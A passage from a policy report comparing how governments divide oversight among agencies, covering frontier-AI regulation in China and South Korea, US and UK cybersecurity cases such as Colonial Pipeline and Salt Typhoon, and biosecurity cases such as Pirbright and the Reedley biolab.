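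The government aligns them partly by having them issue joint rules. In July 2023 the cyberspace administration published interim measures on generative AI together with these four bodies and the authorities for education and broadcasting. The agencies had to settle their differences before publication, and companies then had one set of rules to follow instead of seven. But each agency enforces the measures within its own remit, so enforcement is still divided. Qiao and colleagues list further rules that the cyberspace administration issued with other agencies in 2026, on human-like AI services in April and on AI agents in May.

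Communist Party bodies are a second means of aligning agencies. The cyberspace administration also serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs. The science ministry has a similar role for a Party commission on science and technology, created in 2023. A ministry that disagrees with the cyberspace administration therefore faces an agency whose superiors outrank the ministry. Outsiders rarely see how these commissions resolve disputes, so it is hard to know whether they raise neglected dangers or only impose the leadership's priorities.

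China has a check on release that the United States and Britain lack. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the cyberspace administration. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. However, the assessments focus on risks such as illegal content, discrimination and privacy. The risk of losing control of AI appears in China's national AI safety framework, which is guidance, not law.

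The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A powerful model used only inside a laboratory would therefore fall outside the filing system, much as it would fall outside section 3 of the US order if its developer did not volunteer it.

### South Korea's lead ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It makes the Ministry of Science and ICT the lead agency, answerable for the result. A committee chaired by the president sets national AI policy and aligns other ministries with it, but does not supervise developers. If the ministry disagrees with another agency, such as the privacy regulator, the president can settle the dispute there.

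The decree under the Act sets a training threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for the largest models, ten times the European one. The hypothetical Colossus 2 run would still use almost 40 times that amount. Developers of covered models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the ministry. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it.

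A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Fines this small give a foreign developer little reason to comply, though it might do so to protect its reputation or its access to Korean customers.

Another difficulty is that the Act gives the ministry a duty to promote the AI industry as well as to make AI safe. Biber's work on agencies with several goals suggests that safety is likely to suffer, because new companies and investment are much easier to count than disasters that did not happen. Having a clear lead agency removes doubt about who must act, but it does not ensure that the agency will put safety first.

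### The arrangements by function

The table lists the main body for each function. It concerns frontier models and leaves out regulators whose powers cover only a particular use, such as medicine.

| Function | Britain | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | AI Office, through compulsory notification | Cyberspace administration, through filings for public services | Science ministry, through developers' submissions |
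| Evaluating | AI Security Institute, with NCSC advice | AI Office, which can demand access | Developer's assessment, which the cyberspace administration reviews | Mostly the developer, with reports to the ministry |
| Deciding on release | None | Commission, after launch | Cyberspace administration, for public services | Ministry, if the developer breaks the Act |
| Enforcing against the developer | Ofcom, for content only | Commission | Cyberspace administration and other ministries | Ministry, with small fines |
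| Responding to incidents | NCSC and police | Mostly national cyber agencies and police | Cyberspace administration and police | Science ministry's cyber agency, intelligence service and police |

Every government in the table uses more than one agency, but their powers over release and enforcement differ greatly. Those differences come from what each legislature or ruling party authorised, and the number of agencies is a poor predictor of them. China involves more agencies than Britain and has much more control over what reaches the public. Britain has one of the strongest testing bodies in the world, but the table lists fewer powers over release for it than for any other government.

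### Scoring coordination on paper

Qiao and colleagues tried to measure such arrangements systematically. Their assessment, which appeared in November 2026, is a project of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. For coordination between agencies, it asks seven yes-or-no questions about each country:

- Is there a national coordinating body or lead department for AI?
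- Does that body have documented responsibilities or procedures?
- Has a law or formal regulation given some authority power to regulate AI?
- Is there a national AI safety institute or an equivalent?
- Has the coordinating body published decisions or other outputs since 2024?
- Has the regulator published guidance, reports or enforcement decisions since 2024?
- Have several departments jointly issued AI rules, investigated or taken action?

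A country that meets all seven conditions reaches the top tier, S. A country reaches the next tier, A, if it has both a coordinator and a regulator, with published work from either. It can also reach A with only one of them if the coordinating body or lead department has published outputs and several departments have acted jointly. The lower tiers, B to D, require progressively less.

More than half of the 24 countries reached S or A, which the assessment treats as "relatively stable arrangements". Fewer reached those tiers for some of the work that coordination is supposed to support: about 40% for incident response, around a quarter for incident reporting and about a fifth for controlling deployment. This suggests that governments find it easier to create a committee that meets and publishes than a working system for reporting accidents.

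The second route to tier A explains part of the difference. A country could qualify with a lead department, some published decisions and one joint action, even if no official could demand a model or stop its release. The questions also can't measure whether a warning reaches the right official in time. Joint rules earn the same credit whether the agencies took a month or several years to agree on them. The June episode, in which a warning about Anthropic went to the Treasury before Commerce acted, would not lower the US score.

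The researchers required records of real activity for questions about implementation and declined to add the scores into a ranking of countries. They acknowledge that failing to find evidence does not prove an arrangement is missing, but their method records such cases as "No", so it penalises governments that work in secret. Contributors to the project include Chinese technology companies and research institutes with a stake in how China's system looks, though the criteria are public and others can check them.

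The assessment describes institutions as of August 31, 2026, before Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and before Britain sought new inspection powers.

Germany illustrates a problem with using countries as the unit of comparison. The assessment credits it with EU regulations that apply there directly, but the EU is not one of the 24 entries. Germany's coordination score therefore depends heavily on its national bodies, even though an EU office in Brussels has the power to recall a frontier model from the German market.

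## What did fragmented oversight do in cybersecurity, and which repairs held?

Governments have been rearranging responsibility for cybersecurity for more than 20 years, and auditors have often returned to check the results. Cybersecurity is therefore a better test of divided oversight than frontier AI, where most arrangements are less than four years old.

### Pipelines before and after Colonial

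On May 7, 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company found ransomware on its business computers. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The company shut down its pipeline for five days and paid about $4.4 million. The pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and drivers across the Southeast queued for petrol. The attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

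The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, was responsible for pipeline security. An office in the Transportation Department regulated pipeline safety, such as preventing leaks, and FERC approved binding cyber standards for the power grid but had no equivalent power over pipelines. But the 2001 law that created TSA let it issue regulations, and a 2007 law required it to regulate pipeline security if it judged rules appropriate. TSA relied on voluntary guidelines instead, and the industry maintained that these were enough.

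Few people at TSA worked on pipelines. GAO found that the agency's pipeline security branch had the equivalent of 14 full-time staff in fiscal years 2012 and 2013 and only one in 2014. From 2015 through 2018 it had six, according to later GAO testimony, for a country with more than 2.7 million miles of pipeline. TSA officials told GAO that the shortage had kept them from doing more security reviews. Roll Call's *Pipelines vulnerable under TSA's watch* reported that operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had not identified their critical facilities, possibly because TSA's guidelines did not spell out what a critical facility was.

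Before the attack, Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its cyber defences, citing the pandemic and an office move. Nobody can know whether the review would have found the weak account. After the attack, the company called the FBI. CISA's acting director told senators that Colonial had not contacted his agency, which heard about the attack from the FBI. The handoff worked, but only because FBI officials chose to pass the news on.

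TSA issued its first binding directive to pipeline operators within three weeks. A later version, *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D*, keeps the core requirements that operators report cyber incidents to CISA, name a coordinator the government can reach at any hour, and compare their defences with TSA's recommendations. A second directive in July 2021 required them to write a plan for coping with an attack and to have an outside party review the design of their systems every year. TSA used its power to issue emergency directives without public notice or comment, according to the Federal Register.

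At first, TSA did not ensure that all operators met these orders' requirements on time, according to a 2023 audit by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2023). TSA had no formal system for tracking what operators did, HSToday reported, and the inspector general urged it to finish a permanent rule. SC Media's *GAO finds gaps in TSA's cybersecurity efforts* adds that TSA had fully or partly carried out only two of six GAO recommendations on cybersecurity, although it had completed plans to expand its cyber workforce.

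TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024. Until it adopts one, it has to keep renewing the directives, and a federal oversight board has to ratify them. The board ratified both series in 2024, according to DHS (2025). GAO's July 2026 list of the country's cybersecurity regulations still included the first directive, by then in revision G. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* warns that President Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay the permanent rule.

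The gap in pipeline security has therefore narrowed without Congress passing a new law or moving the duty elsewhere. About 100 operators now have to submit plans and assessments each year, and PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* estimates the total work at 80,231 hours, or roughly 800 per operator.

Fragmentation is hard to blame for the original failure, since TSA had both the duty and the power. The case fits Biber's account of agencies that neglect a secondary goal. Moving pipeline security to another agency might still have helped. In 2018 two FERC commissioners suggested that Congress give it to an agency that understood energy, such as the Energy Department. That agency might have treated a fuel shortage as its own failure, whereas a TSA administrator had far more reason to worry about a hijacked aircraft. But the gain would have come from choosing a better agency, since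 the number of agencies would have stayed the same.

### Dozens of duties to report a hack

A company that suffers a cyber attack may have to report it to several government agencies. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 active federal reporting requirements at 22 agencies, with 7 more expected, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023). The agencies disagreed about what counted as an incident, when the time limit for reporting began and what a report should contain.

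The government could still miss a major attack. Intruders breached SolarWinds, a maker of network software, as early as January 2019, and the company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024). The government found out in December 2020 because FireEye, a security firm that was itself a victim, chose to disclose the breach. No federal law then required organizations to report cyberattacks across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which range from banking to water.

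Congress responded in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The law makes CISA the main channel for reports in three ways:

- Companies that CISA's rule covers must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.
- Any federal agency that receives a report from a company must pass it to CISA within 24 hours.
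- A coordinating council led by the Homeland Security Department must work out how to align the existing requirements.

CIRCIA leaves other reporting requirements in place. A bank that already reports to its regulator will be excused from reporting to CISA only if the two reports require substantially similar information and CISA has an agreement with that regulator. Without enough of these agreements, many companies would have to file an additional report under a law meant to simplify reporting.

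The council, which has members from more than 30 departments and agencies, first met in July 2022. Its report reached Congress eight months late, which officials blamed on lengthy interagency review and clearance. This is a documented case of many offices causing delay, although the delay affected a plan and not an urgent response. The report proposed a standard definition of a reportable incident and a common form. The Record's *DHS floats single cyber incident reporting portal* describes another idea in the report, a single website for all reports. By May 2026, DHS had not reported what became of the recommendations.

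CISA published a proposed rule for reporting cyber incidents in April 2024. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security proposes rule for reporting of cyber incidents*, the agency expected over 200,000 reports from more than 316,000 organisations by 2033, at a total cost of $2.6 billion, and asked for another $116 million to prepare. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved the date to May 2026, then cancelled public meetings in March and April when its funding lapsed. In July it expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

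The CIRCIA reporting rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than four and a half years after CIRCIA passed, most private companies could still choose whether to tell CISA about an attack. Federal civilian agencies and the pipeline operators under TSA's directive had to report.

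The number of requirements has not fallen. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 48 federal regulations, from 27 agencies, that require private organisations to report cyber incidents. GAO and the Department of Homeland Security counted differently, so the difference between their totals does not prove an increase.

| Sector | Cybersecurity regulations | Those that require incident reports |
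|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 19 | 15 |
| Transportation | 22 | 11 |
| Information technology | 15 | 7 |
| Healthcare | 17 | 4 |
| Defence industry | 5 | 3 |
| Energy | 19 | 2 |
| Communications | 8 | 1 |
| Nuclear | 3 | 1 |
| Food and agriculture | 1 | 0 |
| Several or all sectors | 8 | 4 |

A low number does not always mean a gap, because one broad rule can cover a whole industry. But GAO's search found no cybersecurity regulations specific to the other seven sectors, which include chemicals and drinking water. A water company may therefore have no reporting rules of its own, while finance has too many. In 2023 the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to state inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the requirement after several states and two industry groups sued.

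Duplicate reporting can also weaken the response to an attack. Industry representatives told GAO that reporting to multiple agencies left them less time to deal with the incident or improve their defences. They have an interest in lighter regulation, and GAO did not measure the lost hours, but the complaint is plausible because the people who understand an attack well enough to describe it are often the ones trying to stop it.

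CIRCIA has so far not closed the gap in the government's knowledge or eliminated the overlap between its rules. The law created new statutory authority, but that authority has little effect until CISA finishes the rule. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Consulting so many regulators probably slowed the work, but the funding lapse and the White House review would have delayed a single regulator too.

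### Telecom networks and Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. In the autumn of 2024, the public learned that the group had broken into American telephone and internet companies. By late December, officials had counted nine breached US carriers. The hackers obtained records of calls and texts, listened to some conversations, and reached systems that carriers use for court-approved wiretaps. Their targets included people connected with both presidential campaigns.

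The FCC regulated the carriers, CISA was the lead agency for helping the industry protect itself, and the FBI investigated intrusions. Most of the FCC's advice on network security was voluntary. GAO's inventory lists only one FCC rule that requires reports of cyber incidents, and it covers breaches of customer data. The FCC also requires carriers to report outages, but spies who want to keep listening have good reason to avoid causing them.

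Cooperation between agencies helped uncover the campaign. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the agency's staff first found the group's activity on federal networks, before anyone had connected it with the telecom breaches. That discovery helped law enforcement get access to servers the hackers were using. CISA could search federal networks because Congress had given it that power, but it had no equivalent power to search carriers' networks.

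On January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration, the FCC released a ruling that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against unlawful access. It based the ruling on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 law that requires carriers to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps and to prevent unauthorised ones. The commission also proposed that carriers write cyber risk plans and certify each year that they were following them.

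The ruling lasted ten months. Carriers' trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and on November 20, 2025, the commission voted 2 to 1 to rescind it and withdraw the proposal. Carr, by then the chairman, had opposed the ruling while in the minority. The majority argued that the ruling misread the 1994 law and was too vague to improve security, and that carriers had already agreed to faster patching, tighter access controls and more information sharing. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that the government could not enforce those promises.

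Carr's legal objection was reasonable, since the 1994 law concerns wiretapping and the FCC had used it to regulate the security of whole networks. But the reversal left the commission with no general cybersecurity duty to enforce and no finished replacement. In June 2026, according to GAO, the FCC added a cyber incident reporting standard to its submarine cable rules, but those rules do not apply to the land networks that Salt Typhoon entered.

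The government also lost its main inquiry into how the breaches had happened. The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together federal officials and private experts to study major incidents. The Biden administration had modelled it on the board that investigates air crashes. In 2024 it published a report severely criticising Microsoft's security after an earlier Chinese intrusion. It had begun work on Salt Typhoon when the Homeland Security Department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025, and the board never published its findings.

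The board could not compel witnesses, and some of its private members worked for companies that competed with those under review. Individual agencies kept investigating after the board was gone. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. But no agency took over publishing a full account of what each company and each part of government had missed.

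The gap in binding rules for telecom security closed in January 2025 and reopened in November. No new law or money supported the repair, which made it easy to undo. The same commission created the duty and removed it, so the division of authority among agencies does not explain the reversal. CIRCIA might fill part of the gap. Its proposed rule covers a substantial loss of confidentiality, so it would probably require a large carrier to report an intrusion like Salt Typhoon to CISA, but it would not require the carrier to make such intrusions harder.

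### Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

In September 2016 the National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament, counted at least 12 separate teams or organisations at the centre of government with a role in protecting information. Departments were unsure where to go for advice. The 17 largest departments had recorded 8,995 data breaches in 2014–15, but reported them so differently that the figures were hard to compare meaningfully. A parliamentary committee later complained of an "alphabet soup" of agencies.

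The government had already decided to consolidate, and in October 2016 it opened the NCSC as part of GCHQ. The new centre combined GCHQ's information security arm, the national computer emergency response team, a unit that assessed cyber threats, and the cyber experts from a body that advised on protecting national infrastructure. Companies and government departments now had a single place to ask for technical advice and to call during a serious attack.

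The merger left regulation to sector authorities, which set and enforce security duties for essential services under regulations that took effect in 2018. For example, the Drinking Water Inspectorate oversees water companies, and Ofgem shares responsibility for energy with a government department. Sector authorities can impose fines of up to £17 million. The NCSC gives them technical advice but does not impose fines itself, which makes it easier for a company under attack to ask for its help.

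Parliament gave Ofcom a similar role in telecoms. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires carriers to protect their networks, and Ofcom can fine violators up to 10% of turnover. The FCC had tried to derive a comparable duty from a wiretapping law. A British minister or regulator could not abolish Ofcom's powers unless Parliament changed the statute.

An early test came in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts. The NCSC helped coordinate the response. The National Audit Office found that the health service's own digital agency had warned trusts in March and April to install the patch that would have protected them. Many did not act on the warning, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. The department had also never tested its plan for a cyber attack locally, and at first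 people did not know who should lead the response.

Later audits found the same contrast between a strong centre and weaker departments. In 2019 the National Audit Office credited the wider cyber programme with some measurable gains. For example, Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks, which use fake messages or websites to steal passwords, fell from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years. The audit office attributed part of this to tools the NCSC had developed. But it criticised the Cabinet Office, which ran the programme, for starting without a proper business case and for weak evidence about most of the programme's goals.

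By January 2025 the auditors were more worried. Independent reviewers had assessed 58 critical government IT systems and found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were also using at least 228 outdated systems and did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three cybersecurity posts in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Nine years after the merger plan, the main difficulty was getting departments to spend money and replace old equipment.

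The merger largely ended the confusion about where to get advice, which the auditors had described in 2016. The remaining problem lay with the departments and companies that have to follow the advice. The government also announced £1.9 billion for its five-year cyber strategy in the same period, so it is impossible to say how much the NCSC would have achieved through the merger alone. Separate laws later created the new regulatory powers and gave most of them to other bodies.

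### CISA and the National Cyber Director

Congress took a more modest step when it created CISA in November 2018. The law turned an existing directorate of the Homeland Security Department into an agency with a clearer name and higher standing. Unlike the NCSC, which had absorbed GCHQ's defensive experts, CISA did not absorb the NSA's, and the FBI kept its cyber unit. Later laws let CISA search federal networks and demand that internet providers identify the owners of vulnerable devices.

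The reorganisation took longer than planned. In March 2021 GAO reported that CISA had finished only 37 of the 94 tasks in the final phase. Some of the companies and public bodies that worked with CISA also told the auditors that they did not know whom to contact inside it, which shows that a new agency can recreate the confusion it was meant to end.

CISA could not direct other departments' overall cyber policy, and the White House had abolished its post of cybersecurity coordinator in May 2018. GAO warned in 2020 that it was unclear which official was ultimately responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy, and urged Congress to fill the vacancy by law. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in January 2021. The director is a central coordinator who reviews agencies' cyber budgets but cannot rewrite them or order a regulator to change a rule.

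Simplifying duplicate reporting requirements is a fair test of the office, because federal law makes it responsible for coordinating that work. GAO concluded in July 2026 that federal efforts had made limited progress. A voluntary forum of regulators had been inactive since late 2024. CISA officials said that work under a 2024 presidential memorandum had paused in 2025 while the new administration reviewed it, and the review was still going on in June 2026. The White House made simpler regulation a priority in its March 2026 cyber strategy, but by July it had not released a plan for carrying out the strategy.

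GAO sent the director's office questions in September 2025 and June 2026 and received no answers. The office may still have been active, since Cairncross later described work on the CIRCIA rule, but its contribution is difficult to verify. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry leaders on a GAO panel wanted the administration to give the office "a clear mandate" to settle differences between agencies. A mandate alone may not be enough, because many of the overlapping rules come from bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which have their own statutes and have traditionally resisted direction from the White House.

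Creating the post narrowed the leadership gap, because Congress and the public now know which official should answer for the national strategy. The law gave that official a staff and a formal role but little power to overrule others.

In 2025, CISA's resources again fell short of its duties, even though nobody had changed the division of responsibility. The agency had about 3,300 employees at the start of the year and lost roughly a third of them that year through buyouts, resignations and layoffs, while its legal duties stayed almost the same. In March, the Homeland Security Department also ended the advisory council through which companies and agencies had discussed infrastructure threats in private.

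By September 2026, CISA was preparing to fill hundreds of critical vacancies and setting up a new structure for working with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). It will need the new staff soon. If the White House approves the CIRCIA rule in roughly its proposed form, CISA's estimate implies that its staff will have to read more than 20,000 incident reports a year.

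## What did fragmented oversight do in biosecurity, and which repairs held?

Government agencies that regulate work on dangerous pathogens often do or fund such work themselves. This creates a conflict of interest that barely arose in the cybersecurity cases. An agency can have clear authority over a laboratory and still go easy on it, because the agency needs the laboratory's results or would embarrass itself by exposing a fault. The usual remedy is an independent inspector. A gap in jurisdiction normally requires a new law instead, because even an independent inspector can't enter a laboratory without authority over it.

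### Pirbright and its regulator

On August 3, 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, on a farm in Surrey. Three organisations worked with the virus at nearby Pirbright: the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body; Merial, a vaccine manufacturer; and Stabilitech, a small company with a laboratory inside the institute. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and Brian Spratt, a professor at Imperial College London, each led an inquiry. Both inquiries concluded that the virus had most likely escaped from the site. The outbreak stayed local, but early estimates of its cost exceeded £100 million.

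The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed and inspected the site's work with the virus. Defra was also the institute's main customer and paid for about 65% of its work at Pirbright, according to Spratt. Defra's chief veterinary officer sat on the institute's governing body in a personal capacity. The country relied on the institute in animal disease emergencies, so withdrawing the licence would have closed a laboratory that Defra badly needed.

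The virus probably escaped through the drains. Waste water from Merial flowed through old, leaky pipes to a treatment plant the institute ran, and investigators thought construction vehicles had carried contaminated soil off the site. The institute, Merial and Defra had discussed replacing the pipes for several years, but nobody had funded the work. In 2004 Merial asked Defra for its views on a plan to replace part of the system, and an official replied that it was "outwith my competence" to comment on the specification.

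The government asked Sir Bill Callaghan to review the rules. In *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, Callaghan (2007) found that Defra had a conflict of interest, though he did not question its officials' integrity. He concluded that an independent regulator with the right expertise would at least have checked that the drains worked. Defra had worried about biosecurity at the institute, but responded by issuing licences for less than the normal five years.

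HSE already regulated laboratories that handled human pathogens, but it had no role in keeping animal viruses inside Pirbright. Callaghan compared the two systems:

| | Defra, for animal pathogens | HSE, for human pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | One for the highest-risk laboratories in England and four for the others | 15 specialists |
| Annual cost | About £100,000 | About £1.5 million |
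| Risk assessment by the laboratory | Not compulsory | Compulsory |
| Response to a breach | Withdraw the licence, or ask a local council to prosecute | A range of enforcement powers |

The difference in spending is smaller than it looks because HSE had far more laboratories to oversee. Defra spent about £2,700 for each of its 37 licensed laboratories in England. HSE spent about £3,600 for each of the 424 British laboratories at the two highest containment levels, but that money also paid for work on lower-risk sites. HSE's main advantage was having enough similar work to support a team of specialists. At Defra, inspection was a small task inside a large department with other goals, and the inspector told Callaghan that it had lacked resources for years.

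The Veterinary Medicines Directorate also inspected Merial, but it did not close the gap. It visited vaccine manufacturers every two years to make sure that their products were safe and free of live virus. Merial's managers told Callaghan that these standards were the main influence on how they ran the factory. But a safe vaccine is little evidence that no live virus is entering the drains. In November 2007, three months after the outbreak, Merial released virus into the drainage system again.

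Some of the confusion was among the site's occupants. A research council owned the land, the three organisations shared facilities, and Callaghan could not tell who was ultimately responsible for biosecurity for the whole site. Moving inspection from one government body to another would not resolve this, so he also recommended legally requiring the occupants to co-operate. Defra accepted this recommendation.

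### What changed after Pirbright

Callaghan recommended that HSE take over inspection and enforcement for animal pathogens. Until shortly before the review, he had chaired the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, so he may have been inclined to think well of HSE. But Spratt had also suggested HSE as a possible independent regulator.

HSE took over in April 2008. Defra still issued the licences, but the UK government promised not to allow work with live animal viruses in the remaining Pirbright buildings until HSE had inspected them. Defra could therefore no longer decide on its own that a building it needed was safe enough.

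The Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* warned in 2008 that HSE would need more money and veterinary expertise to do the job. Callaghan had also wanted a single set of rules for human and animal pathogens by the end of 2008. HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* explains that the two sets remained separate, although HSE now enforces both.

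Pirbright has not caused another known outbreak since 2007. This is weak evidence that the reform worked, because the last outbreak before 2007 that investigators linked to the site was in 1960. After a 47-year gap, nearly two decades without an escape would be unremarkable even if nothing had changed. The government was also replacing the ageing buildings, in a £121 million programme to which Defra had committed £67 million, and the new drains and laboratories might have prevented another escape even under the old regulator.

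Accidents have continued at other British laboratories. In December 2014, the Guardian reported that high-containment laboratories had notified HSE of more than 100 accidents and near misses in about five years. In one, a government laboratory mistakenly sent live anthrax to other laboratories. An independent inspector therefore doesn't prevent every serious mistake, but these figures can't show whether safety improved, since laboratories may report more to a stricter regulator.

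The reform most clearly fixed the conflict of interest in inspection. HSE, which has been responsible for inspections since 2008, does not depend on Pirbright for research.

### The US programme for dangerous pathogens

The U.S. Federal Select Agent Program regulates a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that includes anthrax and Ebola. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in the health department, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), in the Agriculture Department, run the program jointly. Both agencies must also regulate laboratories they own.

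Federal laboratories had three embarrassing lapses within a year:

- In June 2014, the CDC disclosed that its staff had sent live anthrax to other CDC laboratories in the belief that it was dead. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, though none became ill.
- In July 2014, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room. The room was in a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory on the NIH campus.
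- In May 2015, the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories, an army site in Utah, had shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories worldwide over 12 years, as GAO later told Congress.

The direct causes of these mistakes were the army laboratory's unreliable method of killing anthrax and the failure to search the FDA storage room properly, not divided oversight. But the select agent rules made the anthrax problem harder to notice. They did not cover killed anthrax, so shipments escaped the programme's controls when the sender wrongly believed that the bacteria were dead. New rules in 2017 narrowed this gap by requiring laboratories to prove that their killing methods worked, without changing which agencies ran the programme.

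Before the army shipments, GAO had already complained that oversight of high-containment laboratories was "fragmented and self-policing". In July 2014 it reported that no federal body was responsible for planning and overseeing them as a whole. Agencies had built laboratories to suit their own missions and budgets, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

There was also some evidence of favouritism. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2016 report, found that the programme had referred several laboratories for investigation after they failed to kill pathogens properly, but had not referred two similar incidents in 2014 at the health department's own laboratories. The programme had no consistent written criteria for these decisions, so GAO could not rule out disorganisation as the cause, and the programme would have struggled to show that it treated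 its own department fairly.

The two agencies had agreed to inspect each other's laboratories, but APHIS inspected its own at least three times in 2015, according to Scientific American. Some inspectors also had to work outside their expertise. In one case, APHIS sent a physical security specialist to inspect a ventilation system, which helps keep pathogens from escaping.

### Eleven closed recommendations

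A second GAO report with the main title *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) made 11 recommendations. These amounted to six reforms, because GAO addressed most of them separately to the CDC and APHIS. GAO has since closed all 11 as implemented.

Under a joint procedure from December 2017, APHIS and the CDC lead inspections of each other's laboratories. The programme's two directors meet every two weeks to schedule visits and check compliance with this rule. APHIS also gave the head of its part of the programme direct access to the agency's leadership, which should make it harder for its laboratory managers to interfere.

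The other reforms dealt mainly with coordination. By September 2020, the agencies had created shared training courses for inspectors and a scoring system that directed more attention to higher-risk laboratories. A shared computer system helped the agencies move staff where the programme needed them. They also commissioned an outside review of the programme's independence, which produced eight more recommendations in March 2019.

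GAO closes a recommendation after confirming that an agency has made a change, which does not establish that accidents have become rarer. Still, the reforms appear to have fixed two faults, self-inspection and poor joint planning. They did so without a merger or a new agency, which suggests that two agencies can share a programme if each knows exactly which laboratories it must inspect.

But the programme is still less independent than the British system. If the CDC writes a harsh report on an APHIS laboratory, APHIS could retaliate when it next inspects a CDC laboratory. As GAO describes it, the cross-inspection rule is also limited to laboratories that the CDC or APHIS owns. The FDA laboratory with the smallpox vials belonged to neither, though the FDA is in the same department as the CDC.

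The programme's jurisdiction also remains narrow. In the same 2017 report, GAO noted that regulators in Great Britain and Canada covered all potentially hazardous pathogens, while the American programme covered only those on its list. HIV and tuberculosis are not on that list, so even a fully independent inspector would have no authority over a private laboratory that kept them.

### The warehouse in Reedley

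In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a hole in a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside, she found laboratory equipment, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some labeled with the names of diseases such as HIV. The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen living under a false name, and Canada had a warrant for his arrest. His companies sold fraudulent medical test kits.

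Harper alerted the county and the FBI. Over the next year, several public bodies dealt with parts of the problem, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*:

| Body | What it did | What limited its response |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Closed its investigation after about two months | It believed there were no weapons of mass destruction |
| CDC | Inspected the site in May 2023 and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from their labels | It declined to test any samples |
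| FDA | Led the investigation that ended in Zhu's arrest in October 2023 | The charges concerned medical devices and false statements |
| City and county | Obtained warrants, secured the building and destroyed the samples | They could not identify the contents of the vials |

Local officials told the committee that the CDC had refused to speak to them and sometimes hung up. The agency came only after their congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. Many of the vials had no label or were marked in code, so the officials asked the CDC to test at least a random sample and offered to pay for everything, but it still declined. During the destruction work in July, officials and contractors reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola". Nobody photographed the label, the containers inside did not carry that name, and the samples were gone by the time the CDC replied to an email about them.

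The CDC rejected the committee's criticism. An official told Newsweek that the agency had responded to requests for help and had no authority on its own to investigate or seize samples from the building. The committee replied that the city's request and a court order had given the CDC all the authority it needed.

The CDC's defence does not really answer the complaint about testing, because the agency did not need to seize the vials. The city already had access to them and the county had offered to ship them. CDC officials also gave a different reason at the time, writing in an email to the county that testing was not urgent because the substances they could identify were mostly neither select agents nor a grave danger to the public. The agency probably had enough power to help with testing and decided it was not a priority.

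Zhu's purchases fell into a gap in federal jurisdiction. He had bought pathogens from reputable American laboratories, and no federal rule required the sellers to check a buyer's identity unless the pathogen was a select agent. Private work with other pathogens was largely free of federal oversight if it received no federal money. Merging the CDC, the FBI and the FDA would have given local officials a single agency to call, but it would not have required the laboratory to be registered.

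### The house in Las Vegas

A related case came to light three years later. Visitors to a house Zhu owned in Las Vegas reported becoming "deathly ill" (Howell, 2026, *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*). Investigators searched two homes in the city on January 31 and February 1, 2026, and found refrigerators, vials and laboratory equipment. Zhu had been in federal custody since 2023.

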